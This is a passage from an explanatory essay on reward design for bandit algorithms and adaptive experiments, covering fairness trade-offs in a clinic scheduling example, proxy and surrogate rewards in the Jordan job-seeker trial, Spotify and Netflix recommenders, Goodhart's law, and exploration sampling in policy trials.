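"Reward is enough", by Silver and colleagues, and "Scalar reward is not enough", by Vamplew and colleagues, are partly about different things. If Silver and colleagues are right that almost any reward can produce competence, then a system's competence is no evidence that its designers chose the reward well. Their paper also slightly overstates what a scalar reward can represent. Bowling and colleagues show that an agent whose objective penalizes variance may need to remember its past rewards, and then no Markov reward can express the objective unless the state includes them. The mathematical argument in "Scalar reward is not enough" is sound, but separate rewards aren't automatically safer,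 because somebody still has to turn them into one decision.

### What an average assumes

The five-axiom theorem concerns a single designer with a single ranking. A public service affects many people who would rank its options differently, and the usual reward combines their preferences by adding them up.

Suppose 1,000 patients are due for a check-up each month, of whom 900 live in town and 100 live in outlying villages. The clinic can afford one extra session, on Tuesday evening or Saturday morning, and the village buses stop running at six.

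| Session | Town bookings | Village bookings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday evening | 180 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 185 |
| Saturday morning | 162 (18%) | 20 (20%) | 182 |

An algorithm that maximises the average picks Tuesday, because its average is 18.5% and Saturday's is 18.2%. Choosing Tuesday over Saturday gains 18 town bookings and loses 15 village bookings, and the reward values every booking equally. Counting everyone equally is a respectable principle, but the reward counts bookings, not how much patients benefit from them. A village booking may do more good if village patients are sicker or have no other way to see a doctor. Even with perfect data on benefits, the clinic would still have to decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or those in greatest need.

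Kasy and Sautmann make the same choice in their work on public policy experiments, where "social welfare" is the expected success rate. They note that a planner could instead use a function that accounts for inequality or poverty.

If the clinic could run both sessions and each group used the one that suited it better, it would get 200 bookings and the conflict would disappear. A contextual bandit does this when it can choose separately for each person. The conflict is hardest to avoid when one choice applies to everyone, as with opening hours, bus routes or the design of a public form.

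The clinic would struggle even to find out that Tuesday is ahead. Monthly bookings vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 12, so after one month of each session Tuesday would have only about a 57% chance of leading. The clinic would have to alternate sessions for about 15 years to raise that chance to 95%. The gap between 5% and 20% in the villages would almost certainly show up after one month of each, but a system that records only the total would miss it.

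### Weights, floors and welfare functions

The simplest remedy is to count each village booking as $w$ instead of 1. Saturday then wins if

$$162 + 20w > 180 + 5w, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 1.2.$$

This means three fewer bookings a month. Ordinary bandit algorithms can use the weighted reward once someone rescales it to the range they accept, but the result is that every session goes on the same day. That day is Tuesday at a weight of 1.1 and Saturday at a weight of 1.3. It is still Saturday at a weight of 9, which makes the two groups count equally as groups.

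Maximizing a weighted sum can also rule out a compromise. Suppose a Thursday lunchtime session would get 170 town bookings and 12 village bookings. Thursday beats Tuesday only if $w$ is above about 1.43, and it beats Saturday only if $w$ is below 1, so no weight makes Thursday the best choice. This is the limitation Vamplew and colleagues refer to.

The clinic could instead maximise total bookings subject to a constraint that at least 10% of village patients book on average. With the original two sessions, its best plan is to use Tuesday in two months out of three and Saturday in the third, which averages 184 bookings a month. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) studies the general form of this problem. The best fair policy in that setting also picks each arm with a fixed probability, and the paper measures lost welfare separately from broken guarantees.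 Some guarantees are impossible to keep. For example, no mixture of Tuesdays and Saturdays gets 25% of village patients to book.

Bowling and colleagues use constraints to show where scalar reward fails, and the clinic's floor causes the same failure. The clinic now prefers Saturday every month to Tuesday every month, because Tuesday alone falls below the floor. But it prefers an even mix of the two, with 183.5 bookings and a village rate of 12.5%, to Saturday every month. This violates independence, which requires that a clinic that prefers Saturday to Tuesday also prefer Saturday every month to the mix.

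A concave welfare function gives less weight to a further gain the better off someone already is. It can change which option is chosen only if the designers apply it to the chances that people or groups have. Applying it to the overall booking rate changes nothing, because 18.5% is still higher than 18.2%. Kasy and Sautmann's convergence results carry over directly to any increasing function of the success rate, but such a function can't help the villages because it leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Applying it to each patient's result also changes nothing, because every result is 0 or 1.

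Recent bandit research often uses *Nash social welfare*, which multiplies people's expected rewards instead of adding them. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the geometric mean. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) favours it as a compromise between maximising the total reward and maximising the reward of the worst-off person. The paper also counts it as an advantage that multiplying everyone's rewards by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged, though this is also true of a sum. The product's advantage over a sum is that the best policy stays the same even when designers rescale only one person's rewards.

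If $q$ is the share of months with a Tuesday session, the clinic maximises

$$0.9 \ln(0.18 + 0.02q) + 0.1 \ln(0.20 - 0.15q),$$

which gives $q = 0.3$. That calculation puts every patient into the product. If the product has only two entries, one for each group, the answer is Saturday every month.

Other rules give different answers. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts outcomes from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. With all the weight on the worst outcome, it becomes the max-min rule, which makes the worse-off group as well off as possible. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) considers each person's share in the decision, meaning the chance that the policy picks an arm they favour. If town patients favour Tuesday and village patients favour Saturday,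 the policy that maximises the product of those chances over all 1,000 patients picks Tuesday 90% of the time.

| Rule | Months on Tuesday | Town rate | Village rate | Bookings per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 185.0 |
| Nash product of decision shares | 90% | 19.8% | 6.5% | 184.7 |
| Village floor of 10% | 67% | 19.3% | 10.0% | 184.0 |
| Nash welfare over patients | 30% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 182.9 |
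| Max-min over groups | 12% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 182.4 |
| Village weight above 1.2 | 0% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 182.0 |

All these remedies reduce bookings only slightly because the two totals are close. If Tuesday drew 25% of town patients, choosing Saturday every month would mean 48 fewer bookings, and the break-even weight would be 4.2.

Finding algorithms for nonlinear rules used to be another difficulty. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) showed that uniform exploration followed by ordinary UCB comes close to the best possible result for the geometric mean. Its measure averages over the rewards that accumulate as the algorithm runs, so it mainly protects patients who arrive while the algorithm is still learning. The measure doesn't by itself compare town with village, and *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) lists the case of several agents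 among its open problems. For reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) optimises nonlinear welfare directly, without searching through possible weights.

The clinic could also keep town and village bookings as two separate rewards and postpone the choice. The algorithm would then offer Tuesday, Saturday and mixtures of the two, since none of these is better than another for both groups. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system computes good policies for many trade-offs and an overseer selects one, then can switch to another after a later review without retraining the system. This approach doesn't itself lose any bookings, but it takes more computation and more of the overseers' time, and the clinic must still choose a schedule for next month.

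### Who chooses the weights

Every row of the table depends on a rule that someone chose. Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make this choice alone, because they usually aren't ethicists or lawyers and may not be responsible for the system once it is running. If more people are consulted, someone still has to decide how to combine their answers.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each stakeholder cares about each criterion, rescales each stakeholder's vector of weights to the same length and averages the results. The paper notes that this amounts to maximising average stakeholder welfare, and that it requires a common way of rescaling. The rescaling can decide the outcome. If nine of the clinic's ten board members value a village booking the same as a town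 booking, and the tenth values it at four town bookings, the plain average is 1.3 and Saturday wins. If the board keeps the same preferences but first rescales each member's pair of weights to length 1, the averaged weights make a village booking worth only 1.11 town bookings, and Tuesday wins.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a *social choice function*, a rule that turns stakeholders' stated preferences into an outcome. A rule that always does what the first voter wants also fits this definition, so collecting everyone's preferences doesn't guarantee that the outcome reflects them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises a related problem with language models that learn from human ratings. Developers who pool ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors have adopted a rule for combining preferences, whether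 or not they meant to.

The objective can also hide the question of who decides. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) draws on an argument by Kasy and Abebe that fairness among people of equal "merit" can reinforce existing inequalities when the decision-maker's own objective defines merit. An audit system could treat everyone with the same predicted yield alike and still audit one racial group far more often. Kasy and Abebe therefore also ask whose welfare would justify a decision and who gets to make it. The clinic could let patients vote on the session, and Tuesday would presumably win by 900 to 100. If each group had one vote instead, they would tie, so choosing a voting rule also means choosing how much weight each group gets.

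## Measuring something now in place of what matters later

A bandit algorithm can favour the better arm only after results start to arrive. Suppose the health authority judges the clinic's reminders by whether patients have their blood pressure under control a year later. If the clinic sends its 3,000 texts over six months, every patient will have had a text before the first result comes in, so no algorithm can learn in time to help any of them. If the clinic counts bookings within a week instead, the algorithm can start learning in the second week. Bookings are then a *proxy reward*, a quick and easy measure used in place of the outcome the designers care about.

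Late outcomes also make weak training signals. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a 2022 Google study, points out that long-term outcomes such as return visits are sparse and depend only weakly on any single recommendation. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 15 online platforms. The platforms' experiments typically last three days to three months, but the companies track their main goals quarterly or yearly.

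### Job-seekers in Jordan

An experiment in Jordan shows how much can depend on which short-term outcome researchers measure. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, by Caria, Gordon and colleagues, describes their work with the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a humanitarian charity, to help people in three cities find wage work. Between February and November 2019 they enrolled 3,770 people, 1,663 of them Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians.

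Each person received one of three kinds of help or joined a control group. The cash group got a single payment of 65 dinars (about $92), which they were advised to spend on looking for work but could spend on anything. The information group learned how to prepare for a job interview and what legal rights employees have. The "nudge" group got a four-week calendar for planning a job search, and those who sent in their goals also got text reminders. The control group got only the 4 dinars and the short leaflet that everyone received.

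The researchers divided participants by nationality, sex, whether they had finished high school and whether they had ever had a wage job. These four yes-or-no characteristics make 16 groups, or *strata*. For each stratum, a statistical model estimated how well each option worked, relying more on results from the other strata when a stratum had few people of its own. The researchers then used a variant of Thompson sampling that they call the Tempered Thompson Algorithm. It assigns option $d$ to a person in stratum $x$ with probability

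$$(1-\gamma)\,p_{dx} + \frac{\gamma}{k},$$

where $p_{dx}$ is the probability, on the evidence so far, that $d$ is the best option for that stratum, and $k$ is the number of options. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and four options, each option always keeps at least a 5% chance. If cash is 70% likely to be best for a stratum, the next person in it gets cash with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.61.

The reward was 1 if the person had wage work six weeks later and 0 otherwise. The researchers say they chose this outcome mainly because of the objectives of the IRC and its donors. The short delay also gave the algorithm more time to adapt, about 36 of the roughly 42 weeks of enrolment, compared with about 25 for a four-month outcome.

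At six weeks, none of the options had a meaningful effect on employment, which was 4.9% in the control group. The estimated effects ranged from −0.5 to +0.6 percentage points. Because the differences were so small, the algorithm kept overall assignment shares fairly close to 25%, and adaptive assignment raised six-week employment by only about 0.2 points compared with an equal split. Assignment shares changed most for Syrian women with no work experience and little education, almost 60% of whom were getting cash by the last week.

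The later surveys gave a very different result for the refugees. The table shows the employment rate in the Syrian control group and the estimated effect of each option in percentage points.

| Time since enrolment | Control group | Cash | Information | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.7% | +1.3 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Two months | 9.1% | +5.2 | +4.7 | +3.5 |
| Four months | 5.2% | +3.8 | +1.9 | +0.3 |

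At four months, cash had raised refugees' employment by 3.8 percentage points, or about 70%, and their earnings by about 65%. The evidence for the employment effect is moderate, and becomes borderline after correcting for the testing of three kinds of help. None of the three improved Jordanians' employment.

Employment in the Syrian control group more than tripled between the six-week survey and the two-month survey, which came only two or three weeks later. Caria and colleagues think the difference came from who asked the questions. One interviewer, whom the participants didn't know, made all the six-week calls and asked only about wage work. In the later surveys, each person spoke to the staff member who had enrolled them, and refugees were probably more willing to tell that person about informal jobs. A substantial share of the extra jobs at two months paid just under the legal minimum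 wage, which supports this explanation. So the algorithm's main problem may have been that the six-week survey measured employment badly, rather than that it came too early for cash to have worked.

The team then simulated the experiment with two-month employment as the target, treating the estimated two-month effects as the true ones. Simulated employment was 11.2% with no help, 12.4% under an equal split and 13.4% under the adaptive algorithm. The adaptive design nearly doubled the gain, from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. Some of that advantage may come from chance differences between strata, which the simulation treats as real effects.

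Outcomes at two months would still have been an imperfect target. Among Syrians, cash was only half a point ahead of information at two months, so the algorithm could easily have given many refugees information, which had half the effect of cash at four months. When the experiment began, IRC staff in both Amman and New York forecast that cash would work best.

Employment can also be a poor measure of how people are doing. Jordanians who received cash were slightly less likely to be employed at four months, though the difference could be due to chance, and they scored a little higher on an index of well-being. The researchers suggest that the money may have let some of them turn down undesirable jobs. An algorithm rewarded for employment would rate cash lower when people turned down such jobs.

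### Valid surrogates and the surrogate index

Statisticians call an early outcome a *surrogate* when they use it to judge a treatment's effect on a later one. *PROXIMA* (2026) traces the formal conditions to work by Prentice in 1989. The main requirement is that the treatment affects the later outcome only through the surrogate. With $D$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate, $Y$ for the later outcome and $X$ for what is known about the person beforehand,

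$$Y \perp D \mid S, X.$$

This means that once $S$ and $X$ are known, the treatment someone received gives no further information about $Y$. If this holds, and if people with the better early result also do better later in every group, the option that maximises a yes-or-no surrogate for a group also maximises the later outcome.

An early outcome can be strongly correlated with a later one and still not show how a treatment affects the later one. Refugees with a job at six weeks were much more likely than others to have one at four months. But if cash lets someone refuse a bad job in week five and find a good one in week ten, it improves the later outcome without improving the early one.

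A single early outcome rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining several in a *surrogate index*. The method first uses people whose later outcomes are known to estimate

$$h(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s,\ X = x],$$

the average later outcome for people with early results $s$ and characteristics $x$. In a new experiment, researchers calculate $h$ for each participant and compare its average across treatments, as if it were the later outcome. For this to give the right answer, the surrogates must carry the whole effect of the treatment. The link between early and late outcomes must also be causal, and it must be the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

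The Jordan results allow a rough version of this calculation. In the researchers' regressions, people with a job at six weeks were 36 percentage points more likely to have one at four months, and people with a job at two months were 50 points more likely. Multiplying these figures by each option's early effects among Syrians gives its predicted four-month effect in percentage points.

| Option | Predicted from six weeks | Predicted from two months | Measured at four months |
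|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | +0.5 | +2.6 | +3.8 |
| Information | −0.1 | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| Nudge | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.3 |

The six-week answers miss nearly all of the effect of cash. The two-month answers rank the options correctly but greatly understate the eventual differences between them. Caria and colleagues tested the surrogacy condition and could not reject it for either date, though the six-week result for Syrians was close to a rejection (p = 0.08). They conclude that short-term employment was not systematically misleading but not very informative either. With so few people in work, the test could easily have missed a real violation.

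Online companies have many more experiments to check such predictions against. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of a Netflix metric to predict effects on the same metric at 63 days. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Much of that agreement probably comes from tests in which neither showed a clear effect. The predictions identified 65% of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching, and the 63-day results supported 79% of the changes the predictions identified.

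Estimating the link from ordinary usage records is riskier. People with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, so the two are correlated even if getting someone to use it more this week would not change their use next year. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora on how many advertisements to play, where estimates from usage records were often biased and some had the wrong sign. The workshop's participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, but few platforms have run enough long ones.

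### Spotify's impatient bandits

Choosing one early outcome forces a compromise between speed and accuracy. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) use whatever has been observed so far instead of fixing a single cut-off. They studied how to recommend new podcasts at Spotify, where the reward is the number of days a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A show that came out last week has no complete 60-day records, but it has seven days of data for some listeners and one or two for others.

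The method represents each show by 60 numbers, its average listening on each of the 60 days after discovery. Data from older shows supply a prior for these numbers, including how strongly listening on one day predicts listening on another. If older shows with many listeners on day seven usually kept them until day 40, high listening on day seven raises a show's estimate for day 40. A *Bayesian filter* updates all 60 estimates and their uncertainty each time another day of data arrives. Thompson sampling then draws a plausible set of 60 numbers for each show, adds them up and recommends the show with the highest total.

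Early data help to the extent that they reduce uncertainty about a show's average reward. The paper measures this by the *value of progressive feedback*, which in its model is

$$\mathrm{VoPF} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\text{variance without the early data}}{\text{variance with the early data}},$$

and proves that, apart from a small rounding term, early data multiply the upper bound on regret by $e^{-\mathrm{VoPF}}$. If early listening cuts the variance to a quarter, VoPF is ln 2 and the bound halves. If early listening says nothing about the rest, VoPF is zero and the algorithm has to wait the full 60 days.

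In simulations with real listening records for 200 shows, the team compared the impatient bandit with one rewarded for a simple proxy, whether the listener came back the next day. The proxy bandit's regret kept growing because more data only strengthened its preference for the wrong shows. A bandit that waited for complete rewards did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. When the team replaced one of 60 available shows every day, waiting never helped, and the impatient bandit had less than half the regret of either alternative. These gains depended heavily on the patterns from older shows in its prior. Without them, the impatient bandit did no better than the one that waited.

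Spotify then ran a two-month live test on a home-page shelf of unfamiliar podcasts. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes the existing system, which already aimed at 60-day listening and had beaten short-term proxies in earlier tests. The system scored each show by multiplying the chance that a listener would try it by the number of active days expected afterwards. For new shows it had no estimate of those active days, so it used a fixed default. The new version replaced the default with predictions from early listening. For recently released shows, active days, return days and minutes over 60 days each rose by more than 50% per recommendation seen. Across all shows on the shelf, active days rose by 7%, and minutes and return days by more than 10%.

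The 50% gain is over a system that had almost no information about how well new shows kept their listeners. The version in the live test also did not deliberately explore, so the result supports the prediction model but provides little evidence about the bandit. Listeners tried slightly fewer new podcasts overall, so a team that judged the change by first listens might well have rejected it.

### Netflix's proxy rewards

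Netflix wants its recommendations to keep members subscribing over the long term. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, describe the recommender as a contextual bandit and say that using retention alone as the reward is impractical. They instead use a proxy reward calculated from what a member does with each recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. The simplest proxy would give 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, but they warn that optimizing too heavily for clicks promotes clickbait.

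Some of this feedback also arrives late. A member may watch a few minutes of a series on the first day and take several weeks to finish it. Waiting would leave the system out of date, especially for new titles, so Netflix predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far. It then calculates the reward as if it had observed the predicted feedback. This resembles Spotify's approach, except that Netflix's designers still decide how much each kind of feedback should count.

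Pan and colleagues choose the formula for the proxy reward by trial and error, which they call *reward engineering*. They form a hypothesis about what reflects satisfaction, write a new reward, train a policy on it and compare that policy with the old one in a live test. They report that better models often score higher on the proxy reward but leave the live measures of long-term satisfaction flat or lower them. When this happens, they adjust the reward to suit the better model.

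Newer papers show that Netflix still works this way. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker based on a language model that could favour binge-watching over discovering new titles if it were trained on engagement alone. Netflix therefore gives more weight in training to the kinds of viewing that were associated with long-term outcomes in past data. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix used past experiments to build a better proxy for deciding which product changes to launch, and supported the switch with data from 123 earlier tests.

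Retention is itself a proxy for satisfaction. Pan and colleagues reason that satisfied members should stay, which seems right on the whole, but members who forget to cancel also count as retained.

### Noise and systematic divergence

A proxy can differ from the outcome in two ways. *Noise* averages out as data accumulate. If the clinic's booking system randomly lost one booking in ten, regardless of the text sent, the three response rates would fall to 9%, 10.8% and 13.5%. Text C would still have the highest rate, though the algorithm would need somewhat more patients to identify it. *Systematic divergence* depends on the arm, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. The six-week survey in Jordan probably had both problems. Few people had jobs, which made the estimates noisy, and if people given cash found more informal work than the control group did, underreporting of that work hid more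 of the benefit of cash.

Suppose a news site is choosing between two headlines for the same article. The sensational one gets clicks from 12% of the people who see it, but only 20% of those who click find the article worth their time. The plain one gets clicks from 8%, and 60% of those who click find the article worth their time.

| Headline | Clicks per 1,000 people | Worthwhile reads | Disappointed readers |
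|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| Plain | 80 | 48 | 32 |

A bandit rewarded for clicks will settle on the sensational headline, even though that headline produces half as many worthwhile reads and three times as many disappointed readers as the other one. Always showing it has zero regret when regret is measured in clicks. The sensational headline would be ahead a little over 80% of the time after each headline had been shown to 100 people, and about 99.9% of the time after 1,000 people each.

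A noisier measure would do better here. Suppose the site asks one in 20 clickers whether the article was worth reading, and they answer honestly. After 10,000 people have seen each headline, it will have only about 60 answers for one and 40 for the other. Multiplying each click rate by the share of satisfied answers would still put the plain headline ahead about 99.7% of the time. (Feeds face a larger version of this choice between what people click on and what they say they want.)

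### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Similarly, in bandits, a link between proxy and outcome found under one policy may not hold under a policy that picks arms for their proxy scores. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is less precise and too strong.

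Let $P(a)$ be the average proxy reward of arm $a$, let $V(a)$ be its average true value in the same units, and let $g(a) = P(a) - V(a)$ be the gap between them. If the algorithm picks $a$ over $b$ because $P(a)$ is higher, the value it loses is

$$V(b) - V(a) = \left[g(a) - g(b)\right] - \left[P(a) - P(b)\right].$$

Choosing by the proxy picks the wrong arm exactly when the gaps differ by more than the proxy scores do. A gap of any size does not affect the choice if it is the same for every arm. In the headline example, the gaps are 9.6 and 3.2 percentage points, a difference of 6.4, while the click rates differ by only 4 points. The site therefore loses 2.4 worthwhile reads per hundred people.

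The more arms a bandit tries, the more likely it is to find one that does well on the measured outcome but badly on the one that matters. Suppose the site has ten plain headlines with click rates from 6% to 9%, and 60% of the people who click each one find the article worthwhile. Ranking these headlines by clicks also ranks them correctly by worthwhile reads. If an editor adds the sensational headline, the bandit will choose it, although it produces worthwhile reads only 2.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the worst plain headline. No test on the original ten headlines would have revealed this problem. If writers see which headlines win, they will probably write more sensational ones.

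Optimising an imperfect proxy can still help. If proxy scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, the highest-scoring of 100 arms will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy and about 1.5 on true value, which is much better than choosing at random. Optimising the proxy becomes riskier when the highest-scoring arms raise it in a different way from the rest.

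Most experts at a workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. They named some exceptions, including changes to how a platform judges content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments. For example, Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. People designed these changes one at a time. A bandit choosing among thousands of arms selects for high proxy scores, so it may run into such reversals more often.

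A proxy still works when optimised if the arm that scores highest on it also produces the best outcome, or nearly the best, of all the arms the algorithm can reach. Designers can make this more likely by vetting the arms and by choosing a proxy that is hard to raise without improving the outcome. The same condition applies when listening time is the proxy for healthier behaviour, or approval ratings are the proxy for a chatbot's helpfulness. Designers also have to keep measuring the outcome itself for some people, because new arms and changing behaviour can break the link between proxy and outcome. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

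Bookings are probably a good enough proxy for the clinic to use, as long as all three texts describe the check-up honestly. A fourth text that falsely told patients a doctor had found something worrying in their records might get more bookings than any of the three.

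## Policy experiments that adapt as they run

Even if the health authority accepts bookings as the reward, how the clinic should divide its 3,000 test patients depends on whether it wants precise estimates, more bookings during the test, or the best choice of text for later patients.

### Three aims, three allocations

Precision depends on how much the results vary. If $n_a$ patients receive text $a$, the expected squared error of its average is $\sigma_a^2/n_a$, where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The total error across the texts is smallest under the *Neyman allocation*, which gives each text a share of the $N$ patients in proportion to its standard deviation:

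$$n_a = N\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sum_b \sigma_b}.$$

The standard deviations for A, B and C are about 0.30, 0.32 and 0.36, so this comes close to an equal split. A clinic that cared only about bookings during the test and knew the true rates would send C to everyone.

A clinic that wants to adopt the best text after the experiment needs good data on C and on any text that might beat it. Esposito and Sautmann (2022), in *Adaptive Experiments for Policy Choice*, point out that precise estimates for poor options don't help with this choice, and that the people who received those options could have helped to tell the best ones apart. B's results are close to C's, so B needs many more patients than A.

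| Aim | Text A | Text B | Text C | Bookings lost in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise estimates | 31% | 33% | 36% | 76 |
| Bookings during the test | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Best choice afterwards | 9% | 41% | 50% | 51 |

The shares for the best choice are based on the assumptions that half the patients get C and that evidence against A and B builds up equally fast. Compared with an equal split, these shares cut the chance of adopting the wrong text from about 2.5% to just under 2%. If 27,000 more patients then receive the winner, the total expected loss falls from about 100 bookings to about 70, mostly because fewer test patients get A.

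*Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) treats losses during and after the test as a single problem. After each result, the experimenter either continues the test or stops and gives one option to everyone left in the population. The population's size matters because, if the clinic will text only 4,000 patients in all, most of the people affected are in the test. Kasy and Sautmann ignore participants' outcomes when they design for policy regret, but they consider this justified only if participants are few compared with the people who come later.

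### Why Thompson sampling stops learning

Suppose texts B and C have each gone to 1,000 patients, with response rates of 12% and 15%. Thompson sampling now sends B to only about one patient in 40, so about 250 or fewer of the next 10,000 patients get it. After those 10,000, the standard error of the estimated difference in response rates falls from 1.5 percentage points to about 1, whereas an equal split would reduce it to 0.6. Sending C to even more patients would hardly reduce the error further, since most of the remaining uncertainty is about B.

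Under Thompson sampling, the number of patients who get an inferior text grows only with $\ln T$, where $T$ is the size of the experiment. The chance that a text's results are misleading falls exponentially with the number of patients who have had it, roughly as $e^{-cn}$. Substituting $n = k \ln T$ gives

$$e^{-ck \ln T} = T^{-ck},$$

while a design that always gives the text a fixed share $s$ has an error of about $e^{-csT}$. With fixed shares, doubling the experiment squares the chance of a mistake, so 1% becomes 0.01%. With Thompson sampling, doubling it only divides that chance by a constant. Kasy and Sautmann cite a 2011 proof by Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz that every algorithm with logarithmic in-sample regret has this weakness.

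### Exploration sampling

Kasy and Sautmann's remedy, *exploration sampling*, amounts to Thompson sampling with one extra rule: never give two people in a row the same option. The algorithm draws a text using the Thompson probabilities, and draws again if the previous patient got the same one. If $p_d$ is the probability that text $d$ is best, the chance of moving from text $b$ to text $d$ is $p_d/(1-p_b)$. The long-run shares $q_d$ must therefore satisfy

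$$q_d = \sum_{b \neq d} q_b\,\frac{p_d}{1-p_b}.$$

Shares proportional to $p(1-p)$ solve this. When $q_b$ is proportional to $p_b(1-p_b)$, the factor $1-p_b$ cancels, and the sum becomes $p_d \sum_{b \neq d} p_b = p_d(1-p_d)$. Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to one:

$$q_d = \frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{\sum_b p_b(1-p_b)}.$$

If the probabilities for A, B and C are 1%, 9% and 90%, exploration sampling gives the texts shares of about 5%, 45% and 50%. No option gets more than half of the patients. If more patients than necessary have received A, the evidence against it is stronger, so $p_A$ is lower and the next wave gives A a smaller share. With two options the formula always produces an equal split, so the method is useful only for three or more.

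Kasy and Sautmann originally claimed to prove that expected policy regret falls at the best possible exponential rate for designs that give half the sample to the best option. Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021) disproved this with a counterexample in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*. An algorithm can approach the right shares in almost every run and still go badly wrong in a few, and if those bad runs don't become rare fast enough as the sample grows, they dominate the average. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Correction regarding “Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice”*, accepted the point and replaced the theorem with a weaker one about the probability, given the data, that some other option is best. The counterexample needs more than $10^{347}$ options, although they presume that others exist with fewer. The error matters little for a test of six phone calls,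 but it leaves the method supported mainly by simulations and trials.

Kasy and Sautmann's simulations used the average outcomes from three published experiments in development economics as the true success rates. In one of these experiments, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold water disinfectant in Zambia at different prices. The table shows the results for about 1,000 participants in ten waves, averaged over 100,000 runs, with regret in percentage points.

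| Method | Policy regret | Chose the best option | In-sample regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration sampling | 0.08 | 98.9% | 7.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.13 | 98.2% | 4.2 |
| Equal split | 0.51 | 93.3% | 17.8 |

Exploration sampling produces about 29 fewer successes than Thompson sampling during the experiment, but about 5 more for every 10,000 people reached afterwards. It therefore produces more successes overall only if the chosen option will reach more than roughly 60,000 people. The equal split is far worse on both measures.

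In the other two cases, exploration sampling beat Thompson sampling on policy regret by only 0.04 and 0.01 points. Which adaptive method is used seems to matter much less than whether the experiment adapts at all. In all three cases, even experiments with two waves, and so only one chance to change the shares, achieved most of the improvement over an equal split.

### Calls to farmers and parents

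Precision Agriculture for Development (PAD), a charity that gives farmers advice by phone, used exploration sampling to decide how to enrol rice farmers in one Indian state. It compared automated calls at 10 am and 6:30 pm, with either no text message beforehand, a text an hour before or a text a day before. From June 2019, PAD called 10,000 numbers in 17 waves, usually starting a new wave of 600 every other day. The reward was 1 if the person completed the call by answering five questions.

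| Call | Numbers called | Completed | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am, no text | 903 | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 am, text an hour ahead | 3,931 | 19.3% | 75.4% |
| 10 am, text a day ahead | 2,234 | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| 6:30 pm, no text | 366 | 14.5% | 1.1% |
| 6:30 pm, text an hour ahead | 1,081 | 16.8% | 2.7% |
| 6:30 pm, text a day ahead | 1,485 | 18.0% | 12.6% |

Overall, 18.04% of calls succeeded, compared with an estimated 17.15% under equal assignment, or about 89 more completed calls. There was still a one in four chance that PAD had picked the wrong call type, but the likely alternatives were only slightly worse. The bigger limitation is the reward, which counted a call as a success if the farmer answered five questions, even if they never used the advice. The trial did not measure harvests or incomes.

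Esposito and Sautmann's trial in Kenya did more to check its proxy. NewGlobe, a company that runs private primary schools, wanted to know which automated calls would get parents to read with their children. The trial had time for only two waves. After the first, exploration sampling assigned the six call types shares ranging from 0% to 39%. Parents started the exercises on 8.4% of calls of the best type, compared with 3.9% for the worst. The researchers estimated a 93% probability that they had chosen the best call type, compared with 86% in simulations with an equal split.

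They also assigned a fixed seventh of the families to a control group and used school tests to compare children's reading. Children in the best arm read an estimated 1.7 more words correctly per minute than those in the control group, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 3.2. So engagement was not an obviously misleading measure here, though the evidence for better reading is fairly weak.

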